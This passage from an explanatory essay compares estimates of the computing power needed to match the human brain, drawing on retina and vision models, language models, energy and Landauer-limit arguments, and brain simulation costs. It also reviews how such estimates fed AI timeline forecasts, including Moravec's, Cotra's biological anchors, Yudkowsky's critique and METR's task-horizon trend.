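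A 2017 model by Batty and colleagues, fitted to primate cells, implies about 1e14 FLOP/s for the retina if each cell needs its own copy of the network. Scaling both models up to the brain with the ratios in the table gives 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times what Moravec's method gives on the same basis.

Part of the increase is justified, because predicting a cell's spikes is harder than finding an edge. But the researchers chose these networks for their accuracy, and nobody has shown that they need to be so large. The same problem led to a thousandfold overestimate for the layer 5 cell. The salamander network uses about as much computation on a patch of 50 by 50 pixels as an efficient image classifier uses to identify the main object in ten much larger colour pictures, and the classifier presumably has to detect edges too. Carlsmith treats the higher figures as very weak evidence,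 which seems right.

Simulating the retina's biophysics takes more computation still. A Physics Forums thread, *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, quotes a 1985 article by John Stevens in *Byte* magazine. Stevens wrote that simulating 10 milliseconds of one retinal neuron's activity meant solving about 500 equations 100 times, which would take a Cray supercomputer several minutes. At 30 operations per equation, this comes to 1.5e8 FLOP/s per cell, or 1.5e15 FLOP/s for ten million cells. The Cray's running time suggests that the true figure was higher, but even this one is about a million times the computation needed for Moravec's edge and motion detectors.

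### Image recognition and the visual cortex

Image classifiers allow a similar estimate for the visual cortex, the part of the cortex that processes signals from the eyes. EfficientNet-B2, a network from 2019, takes about 1e9 operations per image. Its top five predictions, out of 1,000 possible labels, include the correct one for roughly 95 percent of test images, and one person who tried a similar test scored 94.9 percent. People can recognise about ten images per second, so EfficientNet-B2 would need about 1e10 FLOP/s to match that rate.

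The visual cortex does much more than label pictures, and people label pictures better than this test suggests. Carlsmith therefore guesses what share of the brain's capacity goes to this kind of task, and how many times more computation the network would need to be as good as a person. The estimate for the brain is 1e10 FLOP/s multiplied by that increase and divided by that share.

| Share of the visual cortex used | Share of the brain | Increase needed | FLOP/s for the brain |
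|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0.1 to 1 percent | 10 times | 1e13 to 1e14 |
| 1 percent | 0.01 to 0.1 percent | 100 times | 1e15 to 1e16 |
| 1 percent of the first visual area only | 0.003 to 0.03 percent | 1,000 times | 3e16 to 3e17 |

The shares have some basis in recordings. In 2019, Cadena and colleagues recorded from 307 neurons in the first visual area of monkeys. The image explained more than 15 percent of the variation in firing in only about half of the neurons, and in those it explained 28 percent on average. A network trained to classify images could predict about half of the variation that the image explained. Multiplying the three fractions gives about 7 percent, so assuming 1 percent looks cautious.

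A classifier that predicts some fraction of a neuron's activity does not necessarily do the same fraction of the neuron's work. In mice, for example, activity in the primary visual cortex also reflects how the animal is moving and where it thinks it is. Carlsmith compares the problem to asking what fraction of a horse's legs a wheelbarrow automates, which may have no sensible answer.

The increase is also uncertain. Barbu and colleagues found in 2019 that the accuracy of image classifiers fell by 40 to 45 percentage points on photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. A model that performed better on such images used about 100 times as much computation as EfficientNet-B2. Carlsmith added another factor of ten for further improvements, which he admits is arbitrary. The choice of task also matters. A network that locates every object in a picture, instead of naming the main one,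 used about 300 times as many operations per image.

The estimate makes figures well above 1e17 FLOP/s harder to believe. They would be right only if the classifier does less than about a thousandth of the computation needed to do the work of 1 percent of the first visual area. That is possible, but nothing in the recordings suggests it.

### Language models

Functional estimates based on language and hearing have the same uncertainty about what share of the brain's work a system does. Eric Drexler estimated in 2019 that a speech recogniser needing 1e9 FLOP/s did the work of more than 0.1 percent of the brain, which implies less than 1e12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. He also equated 1 percent of the brain with a system that used 1e11 FLOP/s to translate one sentence per second, which implies 1e13 FLOP/s. Ray Kurzweil had earlier estimated 1e14 from a program that located sounds.

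Current language models do a much wider range of tasks. A large, publicly downloadable model might use 50 billion of its parameters to produce each token (a word or part of a word). Each of these parameters takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a token needs about 1e11 operations, plus more in long texts because the model also compares each token with earlier ones. At 100 tokens per second, the model would need about 1e13 FLOP/s, a tenth of what a V100 can do, although a V100 has far too little memory to hold the model.

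A person speaks at perhaps three or four tokens per second, so a model producing 100 per second can write out plenty of reasoning before it answers. In the hour that Carlsmith allows for a programming task, the model could produce 360,000 tokens, using 3.6e16 operations.

In late 2026, language models can converse on almost any subject, translate, and solve mathematics problems that most people cannot. They often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person hours. They are less dependable on projects that last for weeks, and they still make confident errors that a careful person would catch. Most don't change their weights as they work, so they keep what they learn on a job only while it stays in their context or notes. They also have no bodies, and nobody has built a robot that can do everything a human body can. The strongest models can do more than the open ones, but their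 developers generally don't publish parameter counts.

None of these models contains ion channels, dendrites or spikes, so any task that one of them does as well as a person doesn't need biophysical simulation. If the model's size is public, we can also estimate how much computing power it uses, and that amount is enough for the task. This evidence is direct and doesn't depend on a theory of the neuron. It doesn't extend to tasks that the models still fail at. They could fail because of too little computing power, the wrong training or a missing mechanism, and we can't tell which just from how much computing power they use.

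The compute needed to run an AI system doesn't measure the brain's compute either, because nobody knows what fraction of what a brain can do the system does. If a system running at 1e13 FLOP/s does a tenth, the functional estimate for the brain is 1e14 FLOP/s, but if it does a thousandth, the estimate is 1e16. The brain and the machine may also differ enormously in how efficiently they do the same job. A person needs a great many spikes to multiply two long numbers, while a computer does it in one operation. *Energetics of the brain and AI* (Sandberg 2016) gives the similar example of sorting a thousand items, which takes a person about an hour and a computer microseconds.

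### Comparing communication

A processor can't compute while it waits for data, so engineers try to balance computation with communication. If evolution did the same, the amount of communication in the brain might indicate how much it computes. AI Impacts, a research group, treated the brain as a network and counted each spike that arrives at a synapse as one link followed, for a total of 2e13 to 6e14 links per second. A similar benchmark for supercomputers measures how fast they can follow links in a large random network. Eight leading machines had 500 to 600 FLOP/s for each link they could follow per second. Applying that ratio to the brain gives 1e16 to 3e17 FLOP/s.

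The ratio is based on supercomputers of one period. Computing speed has since grown much faster than communication speed, so repeating the calculation with newer machines would probably give a higher figure for the same brain.

Paul Christiano compared the brain with a V100 GPU. He estimated that the brain moves about 1e11 bytes per second between nearby neurons and 1e9 over long distances. A V100 can move 1e12 bytes per second on the chip and 3e11 to other chips. By this comparison, the brain might compute less than a V100, which does 1e14 FLOP/s. But if each synapse stores about one byte, it would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100s to match the brain's memory, and together they could do 3e17 to 3e18 FLOP/s. Carlsmith gives these estimates little weight because the answer depends on which feature one matches.

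### The energy needed to erase a bit

A stored bit can be 0 or 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it was before, so that two possible states become one. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow the total number of possible microscopic states to shrink in this way. The surroundings have to make up for the loss, which they do by absorbing heat. In 1961 Rolf Landauer worked out the minimum, now called the Landauer limit:

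energy per erased bit = k × T × ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38e-23 joules per kelvin, and T is the absolute temperature. The brain gets rid of its heat through blood and bone at about 310 kelvin, so the limit is 1.38e-23 × 310 × 0.693, or about 3e-21 joules. A watt is one joule per second, which means that the brain's energy budget allows at most:

20 joules per second ÷ 3e-21 joules per bit ≈ 7e21 erased bits per second

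Perhaps 40 percent of the brain's energy goes to upkeep instead of signalling, but excluding upkeep would lower the figure by less than a factor of two.

Sandberg gives a higher maximum of 1.6e22. He states the same formula but uses 1.3e-21 joules for the limit at body temperature. This is probably a mistake, because the formula gives that value if one uses the base-10 logarithm of 2 instead of the natural logarithm.

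### From erased bits to FLOP/s

An ordinary computer erases bits whenever it does arithmetic. Adding two 8-bit numbers and keeping only an 8-bit result loses at least 8 bits, and the intermediate steps usually lose more. For a precision of N bits, *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) puts the loss at N bits for an ideal design and N log N for a more realistic one. Hänninen and colleagues estimated in 2011 that the most efficient existing digital multiplier design erases 8N² bits. The table shows how many operations per second a 20-watt computer at body temperature could do in each case, taking the logarithm to base 2.

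| Precision | N bits lost | N log N bits lost | 8N² bits lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 8e20 | 3e20 | 1e19 |
| 32 bits | 2e20 | 4e19 | 8e17 |
| 64 bits | 1e20 | 2e19 | 2e17 |

These are limits on computers, and the brain may not do anything that resembles a floating point operation. Turning 7e21 erased bits into a limit on the FLOP/s needed to match the brain requires assuming that each useful step in the brain erases at least one bit, and that one FLOP is enough to reproduce the step. Carlsmith consulted the physicists Jared Kaplan and Jess Riedel, who both expected something like this to be true. Riedel pointed out that perception consists largely of throwing information away. For example, the brain has to reduce the trillions of photons that reach the eye from an approaching rock to a decision to dodge left or right.

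*High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) claims that the brain's computing and communication use only 1.26 times the minimum energy set by the Landauer limit. The calculation starts from an estimate that the brain does 6.24e18 operations per second and assumes that each one erases 128 bits. At the Landauer limit this would take 2.37 watts, and the brain is thought to spend roughly 3 watts on computing and communication. The result depends on the assumed number of operations. With 1e15 operations per second, the same method would put the brain's energy use at about 8,000 times the minimum.

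### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to computation that loses information. A computer that adds 3 and 5 can keep the 3 along with the answer, 8, so that it can recover the 5. Any computation can keep enough information to be reversed. The program can then copy the final answer and run its steps backwards, which clears the intermediate results from memory without losing information. This is called reversible computing, and in principle it has no minimum energy per operation. Factoring a large number into two primes, for example, can take an enormous number of operations, but no information has to be lost, because the number and its factors determine each other.

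A brain that computed reversibly could therefore do more than 7e21 operations per second on 20 watts. Christiano told Open Philanthropy that if evolution had found useful reversible mechanisms, brains might have relied on them from the start. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computers, also thought some brain processes might be close to reversible.

The brain's known biology makes it unlikely that the brain saves energy through reversible computing. Reversible computing saves energy only if the hardware wastes almost none, and the brain's known signals waste a great deal. Sandberg reports a calculation by Karlheinz Meier that a spike takes about 1e-10 joules and transmitting a signal across one synapse takes about 1e-14. The synaptic transmission therefore uses over three million times the Landauer limit, and the spike over thirty billion times. Neurotransmitters also cross the synapse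 by diffusion, which is irreversible.

Other experts used the energy that real biological processes use instead of the theoretical minimum. Cells get most of their energy by splitting molecules of ATP, and 20 watts corresponds to splitting about 2e20 of them per second. Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten ATP molecules to do as much useful computing as one FLOP, which would mean that 2e19 FLOP/s is enough to match the brain. In 1989 Ralph Merkle divided 10 watts by the energy a spike uses to jump from one gap in an axon's insulation to the next, and got 2e15 such jumps per second.

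Carlsmith thinks it very unlikely that matching the brain's task performance takes more than 7e21 FLOP/s. He does not regard this as a hard physical limit, because the best evidence for it is how inefficient the brain's mechanisms are, and that evidence does not depend on Landauer's formula.

### Simulation cost and computation performed

If each operation erased one bit, 1e25 operations per second at body temperature would give off at least 30,000 watts of heat. Markram's figure of 4e29 operations per second for a molecular simulation would require 1.2 billion watts, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. The brain uses 20 watts, so it can't be performing either number of operations unless it computes almost without erasing bits.

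Both figures could still be correct for the computing power a simulation needs. A program that follows a calcium ion drifting across a dendritic spine has to compute the ion's position at every step, even though the ion itself calculates nothing. The computing power needed to simulate a physical process, such as a hurricane, depends on how complicated the process is and how closely the program follows it, whether or not the process computes anything.

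The same gap appears with machines that do compute. A V100 GPU has about 2e10 transistors and runs at about 1e9 cycles per second. Someone who did not know how it worked might assume one operation per transistor per cycle and conclude that matching the chip takes 2e19 FLOP/s. The chip performs 1e14 FLOP/s, so the estimate is 200,000 times too high. A program that simulated the transistors of the 6502, a chip used in early home computers, took about a million cycles of a modern processor for each cycle of the original.

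We can also test the Landauer limit on a machine whose computing power we know. A V100 draws 300 watts, enough to erase 1e23 bits per second at room temperature, which is a billion times the number of operations it performs per second. The chip stays within the limit, but the limit is a very poor guide to how much the chip computes, and the same may be true for the brain.

Sandberg cites a 2010 study in which Monteforte and Wolf measured how quickly a network of simple model neurons loses information about its earlier state. The loss was about one bit per neuron per spike. At that rate, 1e11 neurons each firing once a second would lose 1e11 bits per second, which would need only 3e-10 watts at the Landauer limit. This figure is more an illustration than a measurement, because it comes from a very simple neuron model and leaves out whatever happens inside real cells.

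Sandberg also compares the energy limit with the computing power needed for a biophysical simulation. If the brain has 8,000 synapses per neuron and a program solves the Hodgkin-Huxley equations at every synapse, the program needs about 1e21 FLOP/s. With the corrected limit, that is a seventh of the number of bits the brain could erase per second, so a program that erased 8 bits per operation would exceed the limit. He takes this as a sign that synapses compute quite efficiently. But this follows only if a synapse does as much computing as it takes to solve the equations that describe it, and the transistor examples show that the two amounts can differ greatly.

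*Computational capacity of pyramidal neurons in the cerebral cortex* (2020) uses the Landauer limit to argue that cognition depends mainly on proteins in the neuron's membrane, such as ion channels, rather than on every molecular process in the cell. The limit rules out a separate irreversible computation for every molecular event, but it cannot show which molecules do the computing, because it restricts only the total number of bits erased.

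Anyone who wants to emulate a brain needs enough computing power to run the simulation, however little the brain itself computes. *Information thermodynamics* (2024) reports that the Blue Brain Project's supercomputer used about 4e5 watts, some 20,000 times as much as a human brain, and the project simulated only small parts of a rodent brain. A simulation at 1e25 FLOP/s on V100s would draw about 30 terawatts, more than humanity uses.

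## Using the estimates to forecast AI

Early forecasters used estimates of the brain's computing power to predict when AI would arrive, by asking when hardware that fast would become affordable. Many of their hardware predictions were good, but fast hardware did not produce AI by itself. Later forecasters therefore asked how much computing power it would take to *train* a system as capable as a person.

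### Waiting for affordable hardware

Hans Moravec made forecasts of this kind for three decades. In 1974 he put the brain at 1e12 operations per second. He later recalled thinking that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme could reach that speed in about ten years by linking a million of Intel's new chips. His adviser John McCarthy believed that existing computers were fast enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs.

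Some of the later forecasts in the table come from AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), an imagined debate with earlier forecasters.

| Forecast | Brain figure, operations per second | Machine | Predicted date | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1974 | 1e12 | a million linked chips | about 1984 | nobody built it |
| Moravec, 1988 | 1e13 | supercomputer | about 2010 | supercomputers passed 1e13 in the early 2000s |
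| Moravec, 1998 | 1e14 | $1,000 computer | 2020s | graphics cards at about this price passed 1e14 in the early 2020s, at low precision |
| Kurzweil, 2001 | 2e16 | $1,000 computer | 2023 | graphics cards at this price were roughly 100 times slower |

By 2004, Virginia Tech had passed 1e13 operations per second with 1,100 Macintosh computers, which cost about $6 million. Yudkowsky, however, dates the first machine with that speed to 2008.

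Moravec switched from supercomputers to $1,000 machines because, he argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, nobody would tie up a $20 million computer to do what one person could do. The economist Robin Hanson questioned whether progress depended on cheap hardware. In Hanson and Moravec (1998), he pointed out that if it depended on the speed of the typical researcher's computer, the field could speed up by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest.

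The 2010 date for human-level AI was wrong, although the hardware arrived early. The forecast of the 2020s looks much more accurate, since language models that run on about 1e13 FLOP/s now do a wide range of intellectual work. But companies trained those models on some of the largest computers in the world, so a $1,000 machine was not enough to create them. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Nick Bostrom, 1998) also used brain and hardware estimates, and argued for expecting superhuman AI by the end of the first third of this century, which is still several years away.

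### From running a system to training it

A computer that can run a brain-sized model may be far too slow to train one, because training means running the model many times and adjusting it after each batch of attempts. For example, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero played about 5 million games of Go during training, as Carlsmith noted in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020).

Ajeya Cotra, a colleague of Carlsmith's, used his brain estimate to work out how large a training run might have to be. Her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, tried to date "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors*, a summary by a group that studies trends in AI, describes her main method, which comes down to:

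training FLOP = FLOP per subjective second × seconds per example × number of examples

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. For a language model, that amount of data is three or four words. Cotra started from about 1e15 FLOP/s for the brain. According to Holden Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI*, Cotra then assumed that the model would have to be ten times larger, in case artificial networks are less efficient. Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy, which commissioned the work.

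The length of an example, which Cotra called the effective horizon, is the amount of data needed to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. It might be a second for labelling a picture and months for running a research project. The number of examples grows with the number of parameters, and Cotra assumed the same ratio of parameters to computing power as in existing networks. Her median estimate of training compute for medium horizons is 3e34 FLOP. At 1e16 FLOP per subjective second and eight hours per example, that is about 1e14 examples.

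She combined this method with several others and gave each a weight:

| Anchor | Assumption | Typical training FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | training takes about as much computation as a brain does by age 32 | 1e28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | examples last 1 to 1,000 seconds | 1e32 | 15% |
| Genome | the model has as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 1e33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | examples last 1e3 to 1e6 seconds | 3e34 | 30% |
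| Long horizon | examples last 1e6 to 1e9 seconds | 1e37 | 20% |
| Evolution | training repeats the computation of all nervous systems since the first neurons | 1e41 | 10% |

The remaining 10 percent covers the possibility that all of these are much too low.

Thirty-two years is 1e9 seconds, so a brain that does 1e15 FLOP/s performs 1e24 operations by that age. Epoch AI gives a brain-based figure of 1e27, which would require a brain that does 1e18 FLOP/s. The 1e27 figure probably already allows for machines being less efficient than brains. Cotra raised her median further, to 1e28, partly because the lower figures implied a substantial chance that systems like AlphaStar, which plays the video game *StarCraft II*, would already be transformative.

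Cotra's evolution anchor uses an estimate of our ancestors' total computation instead of the human brain figure. She assumed that an average of 1e21 ancestors were alive at any time, each computing as much as a nematode. Her total implies roughly 1e4 FLOP/s per animal over several hundred million years.

She then projected when someone could afford these runs. She assumed that the price of computation would halve every 2.5 years and that better algorithms would halve the amount of computation needed every two to three years. She also assumed that after 2025, spending on the largest run would double every two years, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the largest economy. The median date was 2052, with about an 8 percent chance before 2030 and 78 percent before 2100.

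### The error that mattered most

That median now looks late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective, puts most current forecasts between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and attributes most of Cotra's error to her forecast of algorithmic progress. She expected algorithms to become about 30 percent more efficient each year. Her main evidence was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed for a fixed score halved every 16 months, but she assumed a slower rate because she thought progress on harder tasks would take longer. Later estimates put the improvement at the frontier closer to threefold a year.

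The computation used in the largest training runs also grew 3.6-fold a year. Together the two made training about 10.7 times more effective each year, whereas Cotra's assumptions implied about 3.6 times. Training GPT-3, a leading language model of 2020, took about 1e23 FLOP. Growing from there to the medium-horizon figure of 3e34 FLOP would take 21 years from 2020 at 3.6-fold a year, or 11 years at 10.7-fold.

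An error in the brain figure would have mattered much less. At the faster rate, the training requirement would have to be wrong by a factor of several billion to move the date by the same ten years. But the faster rate is also uncertain, because estimates of algorithmic progress vary by a factor of ten depending on the task.

Tom Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) extended Cotra's model to include the possibility that AI speeds up AI research. It gave a median of 2043. John Crox reran the model in 2025 with measured growth rates and got 2030.

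### How many years biological detail adds

If the computing power available for a brain-sized system grows fivefold a year, it takes about 1.4 years (log 10 ÷ log 5) to grow tenfold. Raising the brain estimate from 1e15 FLOP/s to 1e22, roughly the figure for a biophysical simulation, therefore delays the forecast date by ten years. Raising it to 1e29, close to Markram's molecular figure, delays it by twenty.

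| What grows | Rate | Years per factor of ten | Delay, 1e15 to 1e22 | Delay, 1e15 to 1e29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, adjusted for better algorithms | 10.7-fold a year | 1.0 | 7 | 14 |
| The example above | fivefold a year | 1.4 | 10 | 20 |
| Training compute alone | 3.6-fold a year | 1.8 | 13 | 25 |
| Computation per dollar, at Moravec's 1998 rate | doubling every year | 3.3 | 23 | 47 |
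| Computation per dollar, at Cotra's rate | doubling every 2.5 years | 8.3 | 58 | 116 |

The faster rates can't last for decades, because much of the growth comes from spending more. Fivefold growth each year multiplies computing power by about 10 million in ten years. If the price of computing falls only 16-fold in that time, as it would at Cotra's rate, the cost of a training run would rise from $1 billion to about $600 trillion, several times the annual output of the world economy. Someone who thinks AI requires 1e29 FLOP/s should expect a delay closer to a century than to twenty years, unless hardware improves much faster.

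These delays apply to running a system. In Cotra's horizon anchors, a higher brain figure raises training compute in two ways, because a larger model needs more computation per example and, having more parameters, also needs more examples. If the number of examples rises in proportion to the parameters, a tenfold increase in the brain figure multiplies training compute by a hundred, and every delay in the table doubles.

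The largest AI data centres in 2026 draw about a gigawatt, which can power roughly half a million chips at 2e15 FLOP/s each, for a combined peak of about 1e21 FLOP/s. The next table shows how many such data centres each kind of brain model would need to run in real time, and how long it would be until a single data centre could run it.

| Model of the brain | FLOP/s | Sites needed | Wait if a site's speed grows fivefold a year | Wait if it doubles every 2.5 years |
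|---|---|---|---|---|
| One operation per spike arriving at a synapse, high end | 1e15 | a millionth | none | none |
| Spiking network | 1e18 | a thousandth | none | none |
| Voltages and ion channels | 1e22 | 10 | 1.4 years | 8 years |
| Concentrations of small molecules | 1e25 | 10,000 | 6 years | 33 years |
| Markram's molecular simulation | 4e29 | 400 million | 12 years | 71 years |
| Positions of single molecules | 1e43 | 1e22 | 31 years | 183 years |

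A program that uses only 2 percent of its hardware's peak speed, as the mouse cortex simulation did, needs fifty times as much hardware. That adds 2.4 years at the fast rate and 14 at the slow one. Running Markram's simulation on V100s would also take about 1.2e18 watts, roughly seven times the power of the sunlight that reaches the Earth.

### When someone might emulate a brain

The biophysical and molecular figures in that table help forecast when hardware could run a brain emulation, while the estimates based on synapses or working AI systems help forecast when a machine could do what people do. A forecaster who puts 1e22 or 1e25 into Cotra's method assumes that AI has to copy the brain's biology.

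Even for emulation, computing power doesn't determine the arrival date, because researchers lack the data to build the model. At current speeds, scanning a human brain with electron microscopes would take about 190,000 machine-years, or 19 years on 10,000 microscopes. Faster optical methods might cut this to about 16,000 machine-years. People who wrote about emulation timelines in 2025 and 2026 generally expected human-level AI to come first.

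Advanced AI could speed up the work, but the physical steps would perhaps limit how much. It could trace neurons through the images and design better experiments almost for free. Technicians or robots would still have to fix, cut and stain the tissue, and neurons grown for experiments take months to mature. Scanning destroys the brain, so a careful team would first test the whole process on mice. A 2026 estimate is that these steps would take at least six months after superintelligent AI arrives, and more likely over a year.

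The first emulations would also be expensive to run. Emulating a human brain with five-compartment neurons and event-driven synapses might take 10,000 to 40,000 high-end processors from 2023, mostly to hold the synapses in memory. If the world has the equivalent of 40 million such processors, together they could run 1,000 to 4,000 of these emulations at once.

### Does the brain's computing power constrain AI?

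Yudkowsky thinks forecasters should ignore estimates of the brain's computing power. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AI will arrive when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. Brains and computers use energy too differently for that comparison to help predict AI. He argues that they use computation just as differently, and that forecasters miss this only because they know so little about how brains or future AIs turn computation into intelligence.

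In his account, the date depends on how much hardware exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware a given amount of knowledge requires. Moravec could plot only the first. The amount of computation that evolution's design uses in the brain is weak evidence of how much engineers will need once they know more.

He also expects that a well-designed mind could need less computation than a brain. Neurons typically fire at most about 200 times a second, so recognising something at a glance can involve only about 100 steps in sequence. The brain compensates by doing many things in parallel. A computer can always do parallel work one step at a time, but many calculations can't be split into parallel parts, so some tasks that take a huge number of neurons may take a chip very few operations.

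Yudkowsky accepts that uploading a particular person might require simulating neurotransmitters in detail, but he finds it implausible that every one of those molecules contributes to general intelligence. However, he thinks the chemistry of learning could require more computing power than Moravec assumed.

Karnofsky mainly replies that the method is meant to put a latest date on AI's arrival, not pinpoint it. If training a brain-sized model by brute force would work, someone will probably have built AI that way or by a cheaper route by the time brute force is affordable. A more efficient design would make AI arrive earlier, which is consistent with the argument. The weak point is the assumption that brute force would work. Yudkowsky doubted it in 2021, and suspected that the GPT design, trained by the methods of the time, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

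So far that doubt has not held up well. Developers have changed their training methods since 2021, but today's leading systems are still large neural networks trained with enormous amounts of computation, and they are far more capable than GPT-3. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds no change of approach as large as the one Yudkowsky expected. It does credit him with expecting AI well before 2050, which he did because he thought that either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better.

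Yudkowsky was right that a precise brain figure can't produce a precise date. But the 20-watt comparison goes too far, because more computation has repeatedly made neural networks more capable, while more electrical power helps only if the computer can use it to compute. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (December 2025), he also argued that badly founded timelines had controlled funding at Open Philanthropy and crowded out saner views.

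### What forecasters use now

AI systems are now capable enough for forecasters to measure directly. METR, a research organisation that tests them, estimates the length of task that AI systems can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that this length had doubled about every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over the whole period since 2019. By May 2026 the best measured system had reached at least 16 hours, and METR considers measurements beyond that length unreliable with its current tasks.

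*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports a guess by the AI Futures team, a group of forecasters, that AI would seriously speed up its own development once it could handle tasks that take a few weeks to a few months. Going from 16-hour tasks to tasks that take a working month, about 170 hours, requires 3.4 doublings, which would take ten months at the recent rate or two years at the older one. Neither calculation requires an estimate of the brain's computing power. But an AI that succeeds half the time on well-defined tasks can't necessarily do a job, and the trend could change before then.

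The retrospective also mistakenly uses METR's results to rule out Cotra's short-horizon anchor. Her horizon is the length of a training example, while METR measures the length of a task that the trained system can finish. Long tasks don't necessarily require long training examples. As Karnofsky points out, a model trained only to write a good next sentence might write a whole essay by doing so repeatedly.

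Other forecasters extrapolate scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test problems, or track the share of AI research that AI systems do. Benchmarks stop being informative once the best systems solve nearly all the problems. Figures on automated research are more directly relevant to how fast progress might become, but they come mostly from developers, who decide what counts as the AI's share.

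None of these trends shows how much computing power a task requires, but a brain estimate can help with that. Suppose matching the brain takes 1e17 FLOP/s. If progress stalled on systems that run on 1e13 FLOP/s, the systems might be too small. If it stalled at 1e19 FLOP/s, well above the usual estimates for task performance, a missing method or the wrong training would be a more likely explanation than a lack of computing power.
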